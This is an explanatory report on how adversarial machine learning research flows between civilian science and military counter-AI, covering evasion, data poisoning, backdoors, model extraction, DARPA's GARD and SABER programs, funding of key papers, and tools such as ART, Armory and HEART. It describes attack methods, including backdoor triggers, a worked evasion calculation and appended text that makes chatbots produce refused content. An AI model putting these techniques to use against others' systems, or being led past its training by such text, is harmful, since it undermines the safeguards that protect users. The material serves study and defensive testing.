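# How adversarial machine learning research moves between civilian science and military counter-AI

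## What is counter-AI, and what does it share with civilian adversarial machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Counter-AI is its military counterpart, which aims to deceive, degrade or exploit an opponent's AI and to test one's own AI against the same attacks. Universities and companies publish much of their adversarial machine learning research, so foreign militaries can read it too. Defense agencies fund part of this research. For example, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded work on robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working under attack, through its GARD program. Militaries keep some of what they do with the results secret, so outsiders have to estimate that part.

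The civilian field grew out of computer security. In its reference taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 2004, when two research groups showed how to get messages past the simple classifiers in spam filters. Other researchers corrupted the training data of a worm detector in 2006 and of a spam filter in 2008. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute inputs that mislead neural networks, and one of them coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Interest then grew with deep learning, and NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

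### Four kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model without changing the model itself. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misreads them. The cases that NIST documents outside the laboratory are cruder. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-checking service that several US state agencies used for benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, some with masks or deepfakes. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute describe a hypothetical military example in which a model identifies enemy armored vehicles. If the enemy knows that the model was trained on pictures of tanks in desert camouflage, it can repaint its tanks in woodland colors.

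Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The 2008 attack on spam filters used junk mail stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence, and filters trained on it began to reject ordinary mail. In the military example from the Army Cyber Institute, the enemy paints a red star on every vehicle it expects foreign cameras to photograph. Nobody has time to check all the training images, so the model learns that enemy vehicles carry red stars. In war, the enemy removes the stars so that the model won't recognize the vehicles. It might also paint stars on civilian trucks, which could draw fire onto them.

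A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoning is one way to plant it. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. Others have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Backdoor attacks are demanding because the attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a similar military case. It solicits research proposals for a program that tests the Pentagon's own battlefield AI by attacking it. In its example, an intruder alters the stored data used to periodically retrain a vehicle's perception model, so that the model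 does badly in one environment, which acts as the trigger, but still does well on the test range.

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning about it, by querying it or by stealing its parameters. A customer of a cloud service can send its model many inputs and train a substitute on the answers. An army can capture a drone with the model aboard, or send out vehicles of different types and watch which ones provoke a response. The Army Cyber Institute researchers concede that this probing takes time and that the army may lose the vehicles. Similar queries can also expose the training data. If an opponent learns that pictures of its new weapon were in the training set, it knows that the weapon is no longer secret.

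The remaining attacks target the software and sensors around the model. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which is sensible for a taxonomy but obscures how attackers are likely to behave. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), breaking into the AI portion of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack for anyone who already has network access. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals to the US government, describes a typical attack on a model's integrity in which the intruder gets into the developer's infrastructure through the network, stolen credentials or an insider, then tampers with the training process. Poisoning attacks therefore often begin with a break-in. In military systems, the sensors matter as much as the servers. One specialist told Breaking Defense (2019) that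 the engine of an F-16 fighter has some 5,000 sensors, each a possible entry point for false data.

### Evasion with numbers

Most of the attacks above need no mathematics to understand. Evasion by tiny changes does, because it looks as if it should not work.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "vehicle" if the total is above zero. Suppose one has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100-pixel gray image, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture of a truck scores +1.5.

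The attacker now moves every pixel by 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 256 gray levels. Where the weight is positive the pixel gets darker, and where it is negative the pixel gets lighter, so that every change pushes the score down. (Pixels already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move; the example ignores them.) Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together they lower it by

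0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.02 × 100 = 2,

and the score falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The classifier no longer reports a vehicle, though to a person the picture has hardly changed.

Random changes of the same size would achieve almost nothing, since about half of them would push the score up. The typical shift would be around 0.02, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. The number of inputs matters just as much. With 100 inputs and the same weights, even the deliberate attack would move the score by only 0.02. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that a deliberate attack shifts the score by the size of each change, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a much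 bigger change than 0.02, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that close to any image, a network should therefore act roughly like a weighted sum. The weights are the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each input changes. An attacker who can compute the gradient can move every input according to the sign of its weight, as in the example. With the same step of 0.25, a neural network for handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

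Whether near-linearity is the reason is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) identifies exactly where a network is linear. It reports that the original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and that the network bent more along the direction of attack than along a random one. This is evidence against the explanation, but the method still produces errors whatever their cause.

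### What the attacker knows

The calculation needs the sign of every weight, so it is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the whole model. Customers can get this access when a company installs its model on their devices, and an enemy can get it by capturing a drone and extracting the model.

With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model and observe its answers, as with a model that a company runs in the cloud. An army does the same, at greater expense, when it sends out vehicles to see which ones draw a response. With hidden-box access, the attacker can do neither. Someone who submits a forged document to a firm that screens its mail with an in-house model, and never learns the result, is in this position. So is an army facing a target-recognition system it has never encountered, which may well be the usual situation at the start of a war.

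Definitions of these terms vary. NIST's black-box category includes attackers with no knowledge of the model, and many researchers add a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Hidden-box attacks also have an academic counterpart, which *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) calls the NoBox threat model. The attacker cannot query the target and has only a dataset like the target's and a general idea of what type of model it is. The attacker can still build stand-in models and attack those, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input computed to fool one model also fools others with a different design or different training data. An attacker's access can also increase during an attack. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, points out that an attacker who extracts a black-box model can continue in a white-box setting.

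Civilian researchers plan for attackers who know how a system works, while military planners would still like to keep that secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises assuming that the attacker knows exactly how a defense works, because nobody can count on keeping it secret, and because a defense that survives a fully informed attacker should survive the others. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that the alliance hide its sensitive AI assets from adversaries as a matter of deterrence. The two attitudes are compatible, but they affect how one should read the public literature. A white-box result, which assumes full knowledge of the model, gives a defender something like the worst case, but it is much less useful to an attacker because it leaves open what would happen against a model the attacker has never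 seen.

### What counter-AI adds

"Counter-AI" has no settled meaning. DARPA's solicitation uses it for techniques to test American systems, without defining it. A former head of digital work at the CIA, in The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI may be the most important AI battlefront*, uses it for the race to protect AI from manipulation. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), Chinese military writers mean something wider, covering attacks on an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power, including physical strikes on data centers. Such strikes don't draw on machine learning research, so DARPA's rules offer a more useful distinction for comparison with civilian work. Under those rules, changing a model's weights to disrupt a vehicle's steering counts as an AI attack, but seizing the steering directly does not.

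Within that narrower area, counter-AI uses largely the same techniques as civilian research, but applies them to a particular target, against an opponent who adapts, and with limits on cost and time. A research paper can report an error rate over a whole test set on a model chosen for the study, while a commander needs a specific system to fail, perhaps at a specific time. DARPA therefore asks bidders to justify each proposed attack by how much it degrades performance, what it costs, and how long it takes to deploy.

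Adaptation is the least distinctive of these additions, since spammers and academics adapt too. NIST describes one team that got past 10 published methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defenses. But academics respond to each other through publications, and the loser risks only embarrassment. Alhajjar (2022), writing from West Point, argues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that military systems will invariably face opponents with the time and ability to construct such attacks, often in places the opponent controls.

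Defense One describes an exercise at China's Zhurihe training ground in which the Red side set out decoy guns and faked the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real forces. Blue fired, which revealed its own positions, and it lost more than half its fire units. The account describes no gradient-based attack, and much of counter-AI may be ordinary military deception aimed at machines. Civilian research offers some support for this. A study of attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages found that criminals cropped, masked and blurred images rather than optimizing anything.

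### Attacking theirs and testing one's own

Counter-AI can be used offensively, to degrade an opponent's AI system, or defensively, to find weaknesses in one's own. *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article in C4ISRNET, proposes offensive measures such as polluting China's language models and attacking the supporting hardware with radio-frequency weapons. The article was still calling for such a doctrine in March 2025, which suggests that the US had none publicly in place. On the defensive side, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advised the US Air Force to go beyond its usual cybersecurity tests and attack the AI component itself.

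The two fields share even their formulas, and a method of attack can also serve as a defense. Goodfellow and colleagues used their own attack to generate altered images throughout training and gave the network the correct labels. Its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST still ranks this procedure, called adversarial training, among the few defenses that have held up, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Commercial testing tools can also serve both purposes. RealAI, a Chinese company, sells one that automatically builds inputs to fool a customer's model and measures how well the model copes. Defense One argues that such products also sharpen the skills needed against an opponent's algorithms. This is an inference about what the tools could teach, and the article cites no case of the Chinese military using them this way.

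In practice, the two uses differ in access to the model. Testers can inspect their own model and run white-box attacks on it. An attacker usually has to steal or capture the model first, or guess how it works, and that work falls to spies and cyber units as much as to machine learning researchers.

### Who takes part, and what passes between them

Universities and companies do the civilian research and write public tools, and funding agencies such as DARPA pay for some of it. Military laboratories and contractors adapt the results, as do hybrid institutions such as the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University operates under a Pentagon contract. Through that contract, the Pentagon funded *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on testing AI by attacking it.

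Ideas, code, data, people and money can all pass between the civilian and military sides. Ideas go both ways. A "red team" is a group authorized to attack a system as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the practice from there into AI companies. In the other direction, a Marine Corps officer reviewed the research on adversarial examples and data poisoning in a master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, then tried both on simulated data.

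Code can move between civilian and military use just as easily. *AI Integrity* describes a classified Pentagon exercise in 1997 in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on American infrastructure and military networks using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. Those were conventional hacking tools, but public attack code for AI could be used in the same way. Data is harder to share when it is classified. Anyone can download a public image collection, but a model trained on classified pictures may reveal something about them to anyone who can query it, so its owner has a reason to withhold both the model and the pictures.

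Researchers and funding often move together between civilian and military institutions. Alhajjar held a research appointment at NIST before he moved to West Point, where he taught cadets and worked at the Army Cyber Institute. His grants came from two civilian agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and from the National Security Agency and the Army Research Laboratory.

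## How much open research on attacking AI is paid for by defense agencies?

Defense agencies fund a visible share of the open research on attacking AI, but nobody seems to have measured how large it is. NIST's count of more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 doesn't sort them by funder. The best evidence is the acknowledgments at the end of papers, where researchers usually name their funders, often because the grant requires it. Acknowledgments rarely say how much each funder gave, and one acknowledgment may cover several authors with unrelated grants.

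### Who paid for six well-known papers

The Army Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office paid for part of the work in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016), and Google paid for Papernot's doctoral fellowship. The paper showed that an attacker can fool a model with only black-box access, meaning the ability to query it and see its answers. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on a remote model's answers and used the substitute to compute adversarial examples. After 800 queries, a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the altered images, and one hosted by Google misclassified 89%.

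In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a way of training a network that leaves existing attacks without a usable gradient. The defense had cut those attacks' success rate on handwritten digits to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner redesigned the attack and succeeded every time. They credit the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and the Hewlett Foundation.

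In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) developed a defense, the version of adversarial training that later research uses as a benchmark. They attacked each training image repeatedly, in small steps, and trained the network on the results. On a standard set of small color photographs, their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack they tried. They list the National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation as funders, and no defense agency.

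*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested printed patterns meant to keep object detectors from detecting a person. The best sweatshirts worked about half the time against the detector they were designed for, but poorly against others. The paper lists only Facebook AI as a funder, for partial support, so it is unclear who paid for the rest.

In the example NIST describes, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defenses. Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, acknowledges funding from DARPA, IARPA (the research agency of the US intelligence services), the National Science Foundation, Google, Swiss and German public funders, and Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker.

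The most recent of the six, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), showed that adding automatically generated text to a request could make chatbots produce content that their developers had trained them to refuse. DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the research, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied computing power.

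| Paper | Subject | US defense or intelligence funders | Other stated funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Attacks through queries alone | Army Research Laboratory, Army Research Office | Google |
| Carlini and Wagner | Stronger evasion attacks | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Hewlett Foundation |
| Madry and colleagues | Adversarial training | None stated | National Science Foundation, Google, Sloan Foundation |
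| *Making an Invisibility Cloak* | Hiding people from detectors | None stated | Facebook AI |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Breaking published defenses | DARPA, IARPA | National Science Foundation, Google, Open Philanthropy, Swiss and German public funders |
| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | Getting past a language model's training | DARPA, Air Force Research Laboratory, Army Research Office | National Science Foundation, Center for AI Safety (computing) |

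Four of the six papers list defense or intelligence funding, and all four also list civilian funding. We can't estimate the proportion for the whole field from six papers picked for their fame, because most papers are obscure. But these six do show that a paper's subject is a poor guide to who paid for it. The paper with the most obvious military use, hiding people from cameras, lists only a social media company as a funder, while the Air Force helped fund Carlini and Wagner's attacks on images of digits and everyday objects.

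### GARD's design

The grants in the table paid for many kinds of work, and an outsider can't easily tell what the agencies wanted from them. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) is easier to study because DARPA published its requirements in detail. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the program's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, said researchers had rushed machine learning into use while paying little attention to its weaknesses.

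DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, described an arms race that defenders were losing, in which researchers built each defense against particular attacks and someone soon found another attack that got around it. DARPA therefore refused to fund work aimed solely at a specific attack. It asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that hold against broad classes of attack, and a better way to test them.

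The program was planned to last 48 months. The first phase, lasting 12 months, covered models with a single sensor, such as one camera. The next two phases, lasting 18 months each, added several sensors of one type and then mixtures such as video with sound, along with defenses that adapt during an attack. Every defense team had to work on still images and either audio or video.

DARPA separated the people who built defenses from the people who tested them. Some teams would work on theory, defenses, or both. A different team would build the testbed, and no organization could hold awards on both sides. A government evaluator would then design the test scenarios. This arrangement addresses a weakness in academic work, where the inventors of a defense usually choose the attacks they test it against. Defensive distillation, for example, looked nearly perfect against the attacks available when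 its inventors tested it, but Carlini and Wagner later broke it.

DARPA also limited GARD to published attacks and ruled inventing new ones out of scope, which seems odd for a military program. If there were too few published attacks for a project, the government would negotiate a change to the work. The testing team had to add new attacks as other researchers published them, and could adapt them to the scenarios, for example by moving a digital attack into the physical world. Attacks on military systems and work with military datasets were also out of scope. DARPA classed GARD as basic research on machine learning in general.

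It can be hard to tell adapting an attack from inventing one. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, credit support under GARD's number and describe their method as "a novel attack". Most of them worked at Intel, which led one of GARD's teams. Printing and photographing an image normally destroys changes too small for people to notice. To make such changes survive, they measured the error on the real photograph, then corrected the digital image as if the printer and camera had changed nothing.

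Researchers printed six photographs, and a standard classifier recognized five. When they changed each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255 before printing, it recognized none. With an ordinary digital attack of the same size, it recognized three of the prints. In a driving simulator, a small altered patch cut an object detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 43.3% to 4.2%.

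Intel may not have broken the rule. Earlier researchers had used the same mathematical shortcut to defeat digital defenses, so the work could count as an adaptation. The paper also appeared in November 2024, after the planned 48 months, and DARPA had left itself room to renegotiate. But GARD still funded at least one paper whose authors thought their attack was new, and a ban on inventing attacks is hard to enforce when researchers need strong attacks to test their defenses properly.

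### GARD's targets

DARPA set numerical targets, which are worth working through because they show how much it hoped for. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The attack has cost it 80 points. The Defense Figure of Merit is the share of those points that a defense wins back:

(accuracy with the defense − accuracy without it) ÷ (normal accuracy − accuracy without it),

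where both accuracies in the top line are under attack. A defense that raises accuracy from 10% to 34% scores 24 ÷ 80 = 0.3, which was the target for the first phase. For images the target rose to 0.7 in the second phase and 0.95 in the third. In this example, 0.95 means accuracy of 86% under attack, almost as good as with no attack at all.

DARPA also divided the points each new defense recovered by the points an existing defense recovered. For images, this ratio had to reach 1.3 in the first phase and 3 in the third. For sound and video, it had to reach 100 in the third phase. The example has only 80 points to recover, so a ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than one point.

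DARPA named the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues as an example of an existing defense. On their own test, their network kept 45.8% accuracy, while a similar undefended network got nothing right. A ratio of 3 would have been impossible there, because tripling that gain would require accuracy of about 137%. The targets made sense only if GARD's tests were so much harder than the academic ones that the old defense did badly on them. DARPA did plan harder tests, with larger images, physical objects, and limits on time and computing power. But GARD still depended on open research to measure its progress, because its yardstick was a civilian-funded method.

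### Who did the work, and what came of it

Intel announced in April 2020 that it would lead a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology in DARPA's GARD program, a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort (Intel, 2020). The team would start by checking whether the objects a model detects make sense together in space and over time. According to Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing*, 15 other organizations are involved, including IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. DARPA's *GARD* web page credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the program's public testing software and data.

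The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. DARPA hadn't fixed the size of the awards in advance, and the program's total cost is unclear. At $10 million a year, it would have cost about $40 million over four years, or around 2% of the more than $2 billion DARPA says it has invested in AI since 2018.

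There is little public evidence of how well GARD's defenses work. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said at an online event that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of them. He gave no test figures, and DARPA doesn't seem to have published how the defenses scored against its 2019 targets. Even the best defense available in this field may still fail most of the time, so "state of the art" is a modest claim.

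Other evidence suggests that DARPA did not get the general solution it asked for. Xu and colleagues, writing after the program's planned end, report that no computationally efficient defense is in wide use. Defenses that do work typically require at least ten times as much computation to train or run a model. Adversarial training, still one of the few defenses to have held up, predates GARD. GARD's teams are therefore unlikely to have reached 0.95 except in narrow conditions. They may have made progress on particular sensors or attacks, but outsiders can't tell how much without the scores.

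### What share of the field this buys

If a paper costs between $100,000 and $200,000 in salaries and computing, which is an assumption, $10 million a year would pay for 50 to 100 papers. NIST's count works out to about 3,000 papers a year, so GARD could have paid for roughly 2% or 3% of them. Part of its budget went to the testbed and the evaluations, which would lower that share.

Counting acknowledgments would give a higher figure, because many papers have more than one funder. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) lists only GARD, but *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) also lists three National Science Foundation awards. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) lists GARD, the Navy, the Army, NIST and the National Science Foundation. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness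 with Rejection* (2023), GARD money supported three of the researchers, and separate Air Force, Army and National Science Foundation grants paid for other parts. Counting all four as GARD papers credits DARPA with work that others largely paid for, but dividing each paper among its funders requires guessing the proportions.

Both methods also have to account for the difference between attack research and defense research. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), which breaks one published defense, estimates that researchers publish hundreds of defenses against adversarial examples every year. Much of GARD's money went to defense research, though defense papers normally include attacks to test the defense. Defense agencies could pay for a larger or smaller share of attack research than of the field as a whole. All four papers in the table that were funded by defense agencies are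 attack papers, but this is partly because of how the table's six papers were chosen.

### Funders outside the United States

Defense money funds open research in other countries too. In South Korea, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration and the Agency for Defense Development funded a research center that supported *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). South Korea's civilian science ministry and Korea University also contributed, and the Center for AI Safety supplied much of the computing power, as it did for the American work on chatbots. US intelligence money also funds researchers abroad. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), written by researchers in Tübingen, was supported by German government grants, a Bosch foundation, and an IARPA contract. Tramèr and colleagues list the same contract in their acknowledgment as support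 for Wieland Brendel, the team's German-funded member. A paper's country of origin can therefore be a misleading guide to its funding, though these cases don't show how common such funding is.

### What a sponsor can steer

The dates of the awards suggest that a defense agency which pays for a paper doesn't necessarily decide what is in it. US defense award numbers include two digits for the fiscal year, such as the 19 in HR001119S0026, GARD's 2019 solicitation. By this reading, the Air Force grant behind Carlini and Wagner's paper dates from 2012, a year before researchers found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. The Air Force therefore can't have asked for attacks on defensive distillation, which didn't yet exist. The agreement through which DARPA and the Air Force supported the 2023 work on language models dates from 2015, long before chatbots of this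 kind existed.

Tramèr and colleagues' DARPA contract dates from fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, and their paper first appeared in February 2020. By then the contract was at most five months old, so they probably did much of the thinking for the paper before the contract began.

Agencies can amend an old award and talk to the researchers while it runs. How much they do so depends partly on the award's legal form. Under US law, agencies are expected to take a substantial part in work funded by a cooperative agreement, but not in work funded by a grant. Papernot and colleagues had one of each from the Army. The cooperative agreement at least leaves room for Army scientists to influence the research, although the acknowledgment includes the standard disclaimer that the conclusions are not the official policy of the Army Research Laboratory or the US government.

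A program like GARD gives the sponsor far more control. DARPA reviewed the teams twice a year, received quarterly technical reports and held monthly calls with them. It could also decide what they worked on. It excluded data theft and privacy, so teams could not use GARD money to study how to extract a model's training data. It asked for defenses against attackers with black-box access, which it said researchers had rarely considered. It also required tests with physical objects and limits on computing power. Military users would care about these conditions more than most academics do, and DARPA could set them without involving any military systems.

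This probably did not shift the whole field. Xu and colleagues note that changes spread across a whole image are still the most studied kind of attack. In 2019, DARPA had already said that most research in the field was on such digital changes, and that physical attacks mattered more for real systems. A program that funds a few percent of a field's papers can change what its own teams study, but it is unlikely to redirect the rest.

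Defense money can matter even where the sponsor gives no instructions, if the research wouldn't happen without it. The better-known questions would probably have been studied anyway, since companies and civilian agencies paid for adversarial training and the invisibility cloak, and companies helped pay for Carlini and Wagner's paper. Attacks on physical sensors may be different. Xu and colleagues quote a remark that the organizers of Black Hat, a large security conference, were reluctant to accept talks on fooling vision systems because "industry hasn't cared much". Where industry takes little interest, a defense agency may be one of the few funders, and its choice of questions then has more influence on what gets studied.

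DARPA also steered the research by keeping it open when it could have made it secret. It required GARD's theorists to write publishable papers. In DARPA (2021), a statement on GARD's software, Bruce Draper, who then managed the program, compared this approach to cryptography, where public attempts to break systems have made them better. A secret program would have given outsiders nothing to check, but it might also have invented its own attacks. DARPA chose to ban new attacks in GARD, but in 2025 it chose differently for SABER, where bidders propose the attacks themselves.

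## How do published attacks and tools reach military programs?

Staff in military programs get published attacks and tools by downloading the code, reading the papers, and hiring the companies and universities that wrote them. For example, IBM released a software library for researchers and developers in 2018 and has since produced a version the Pentagon can use to test its image-recognition models.

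### From an IBM library to a Pentagon test kit

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python collection of attacks and defenses. A user connects a trained model to it, picks an attack, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. ART has standard connections for the most popular machine learning packages, so the same attack runs on models built with different packages. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists as intended users both researchers who want to compare new attacks or defenses on a large scale and developers of secure applications. IBM released the code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. In mid-2020 IBM handed the project to a branch of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software.

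DARPA paid IBM to improve ART, and the improved code stayed public. The library began outside GARD, as what DARPA (2021) calls an "academic-to-academic sharing platform", and the program set out to make it a standard tool by adding datasets, evaluation methods and complete test procedures. In VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*, Nathalie Baracaldo Angel, a manager of AI security work at IBM, confirms that DARPA funded the library's upkeep and extension. She also lists what it had gained since 2018, including support for object detection, object tracking and audio. These additions suited GARD's requirements and also suit military users, who often have to find a vehicle in a scene before they can identify it. Angel didn't say which additions DARPA paid for, and many outside contributors also work on ART.

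Two Six Technologies, a GARD contractor, built Armory on top of ART. ART supplies most of the attacks, and Armory supplies the rest of the experiment, including test scenarios and datasets from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Anyone can use Armory to rerun a test under the same conditions, or to change the scenario and see whether the defense still works.

DARPA also published Armory and two aids for testers. The first, APRICOT, is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the physical world. The second, a collection from Google Research, contains defenses known to be broken, so that testers can practice finding the flaws. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*) that the intended users included the military, other parts of the government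 and private companies.

By March 2024, when Turek spoke about the handover, some of GARD's tools had reached the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed the adoption of AI across the department. Turek didn't name the tools, but according to DefenseScoop, he said that CDAO could customize them for military use and that the open-source versions would also serve everyone else.

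Turek may have meant ART and Armory. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck from February 2024, a month before he spoke, lists both among the software for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that supplies testing tools to the rest of the Pentagon. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also lists both as available to researchers. According to Bennet's *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (2022), CDAO had been looking for companies to build JATIC prototypes since November 2022.

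CDAO could have downloaded both tools itself, so the handover probably mattered mainly because it settled who would adapt them. CDAO says its main problems include testers who know little about AI and tools that are difficult to use across the Pentagon's many computing environments, and more attacks would solve neither. CDAO says it wants to get testers without machine learning expertise 80% to 90% of the way to a solution. JATIC tests only the AI model, not the vehicle or weapon around it, because a tool for testing models can serve many missions. It initially focused on models that classify images or detect objects.

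### HEART

IBM made the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) with JATIC to meet these needs. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a short page for the DATAWorks conference, gives drones and surveillance as examples of HEART's intended uses.

HEART is mostly a selection from ART. Its documentation sorts the methods by attack properties that matter to a military tester, including whether someone could carry out the attack physically, what kind of change it makes to the input, and whether it needs white-box or black-box access. IBM added a common format for working with other JATIC tools, records that document each assessment, written guides, and an application for people who do little programming. The source file for version 0.4.4 of IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* is only 23 kilobytes, so the attack algorithms must still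 come largely from ART. The word "hardened" is a little misleading, because HEART makes attacks easier to run in a Pentagon test but doesn't make any model harder to attack.

IBM's *heart-library* has modules for attacks, connections to the model under test, and measurements, but none for defenses, although ART contains 37 defenses. GARD was a program for defenses, yet its most visible contribution to the Pentagon's test kit is a convenient way to run attacks. This makes sense for a testing office, and CDAO may have received defenses separately, since Turek mentioned both. But defenses that worked broadly would be an obvious addition to such a kit.

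HEART is public, and its software index entry, *heart-library*, lists the same MIT license as ART. CDAO is stricter about its collection of JATIC tools, which its slides offer to people with an email address from the military, the government or a government-sponsored research center. Outsiders can therefore inspect HEART but can't tell whether Pentagon testers use the same version or a modified one.

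A military program that relies on public code also depends on the people who maintain it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 public tools in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. As of January 21, 2026, the main code of only five had changed in the previous 180 days. One of the five was ART, which has 74 attacks and has had 109 contributors. CleverHans had not changed since 2023, although more than 6,400 users had bookmarked it. The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years.

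An inactive tool may still work, but updates to the packages it relies on can break it, and it won't include newer attacks. The original Armory has also gone inactive. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a 2025 index entry, dates its last change to January 2024, when GARD was winding down. A few months earlier, Two Six Labs had published a successor, *armory-library* (2023), which also takes its attacks from ART. ART has had the support of a large company, a foundation and DARPA, which may be why it survived when most of the other tools stalled.

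### Contractors and university teams

The companies that wrote the code also brought it into military programs. IBM developed ART on its own, extended it for DARPA and then adapted it for CDAO. Two Six built Armory for DARPA, and CDAO lists the company as Armory's developer in JATIC. Universities do the same kind of work on a smaller scale. The University of Chicago helped produce GARD's public test materials, and MIT develops two other JATIC tools, one of which was already open source.

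A contractor can also publish what it makes for a military customer, as the software company Kitware has done. Its XAI Toolkit was already public when JATIC adopted it. The toolkit marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer, which can help a tester see why the model failed. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate the effects of real sensors, so that testers can see how a model copes with ordinary degradation, without any attacker. CDAO's 2024 slides don't mark this second toolkit as existing open-source software, which suggests that Kitware developed it within the program. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports that the company has made both toolkits open source and received $2.2 million from the Pentagon for a second, one-year phase.

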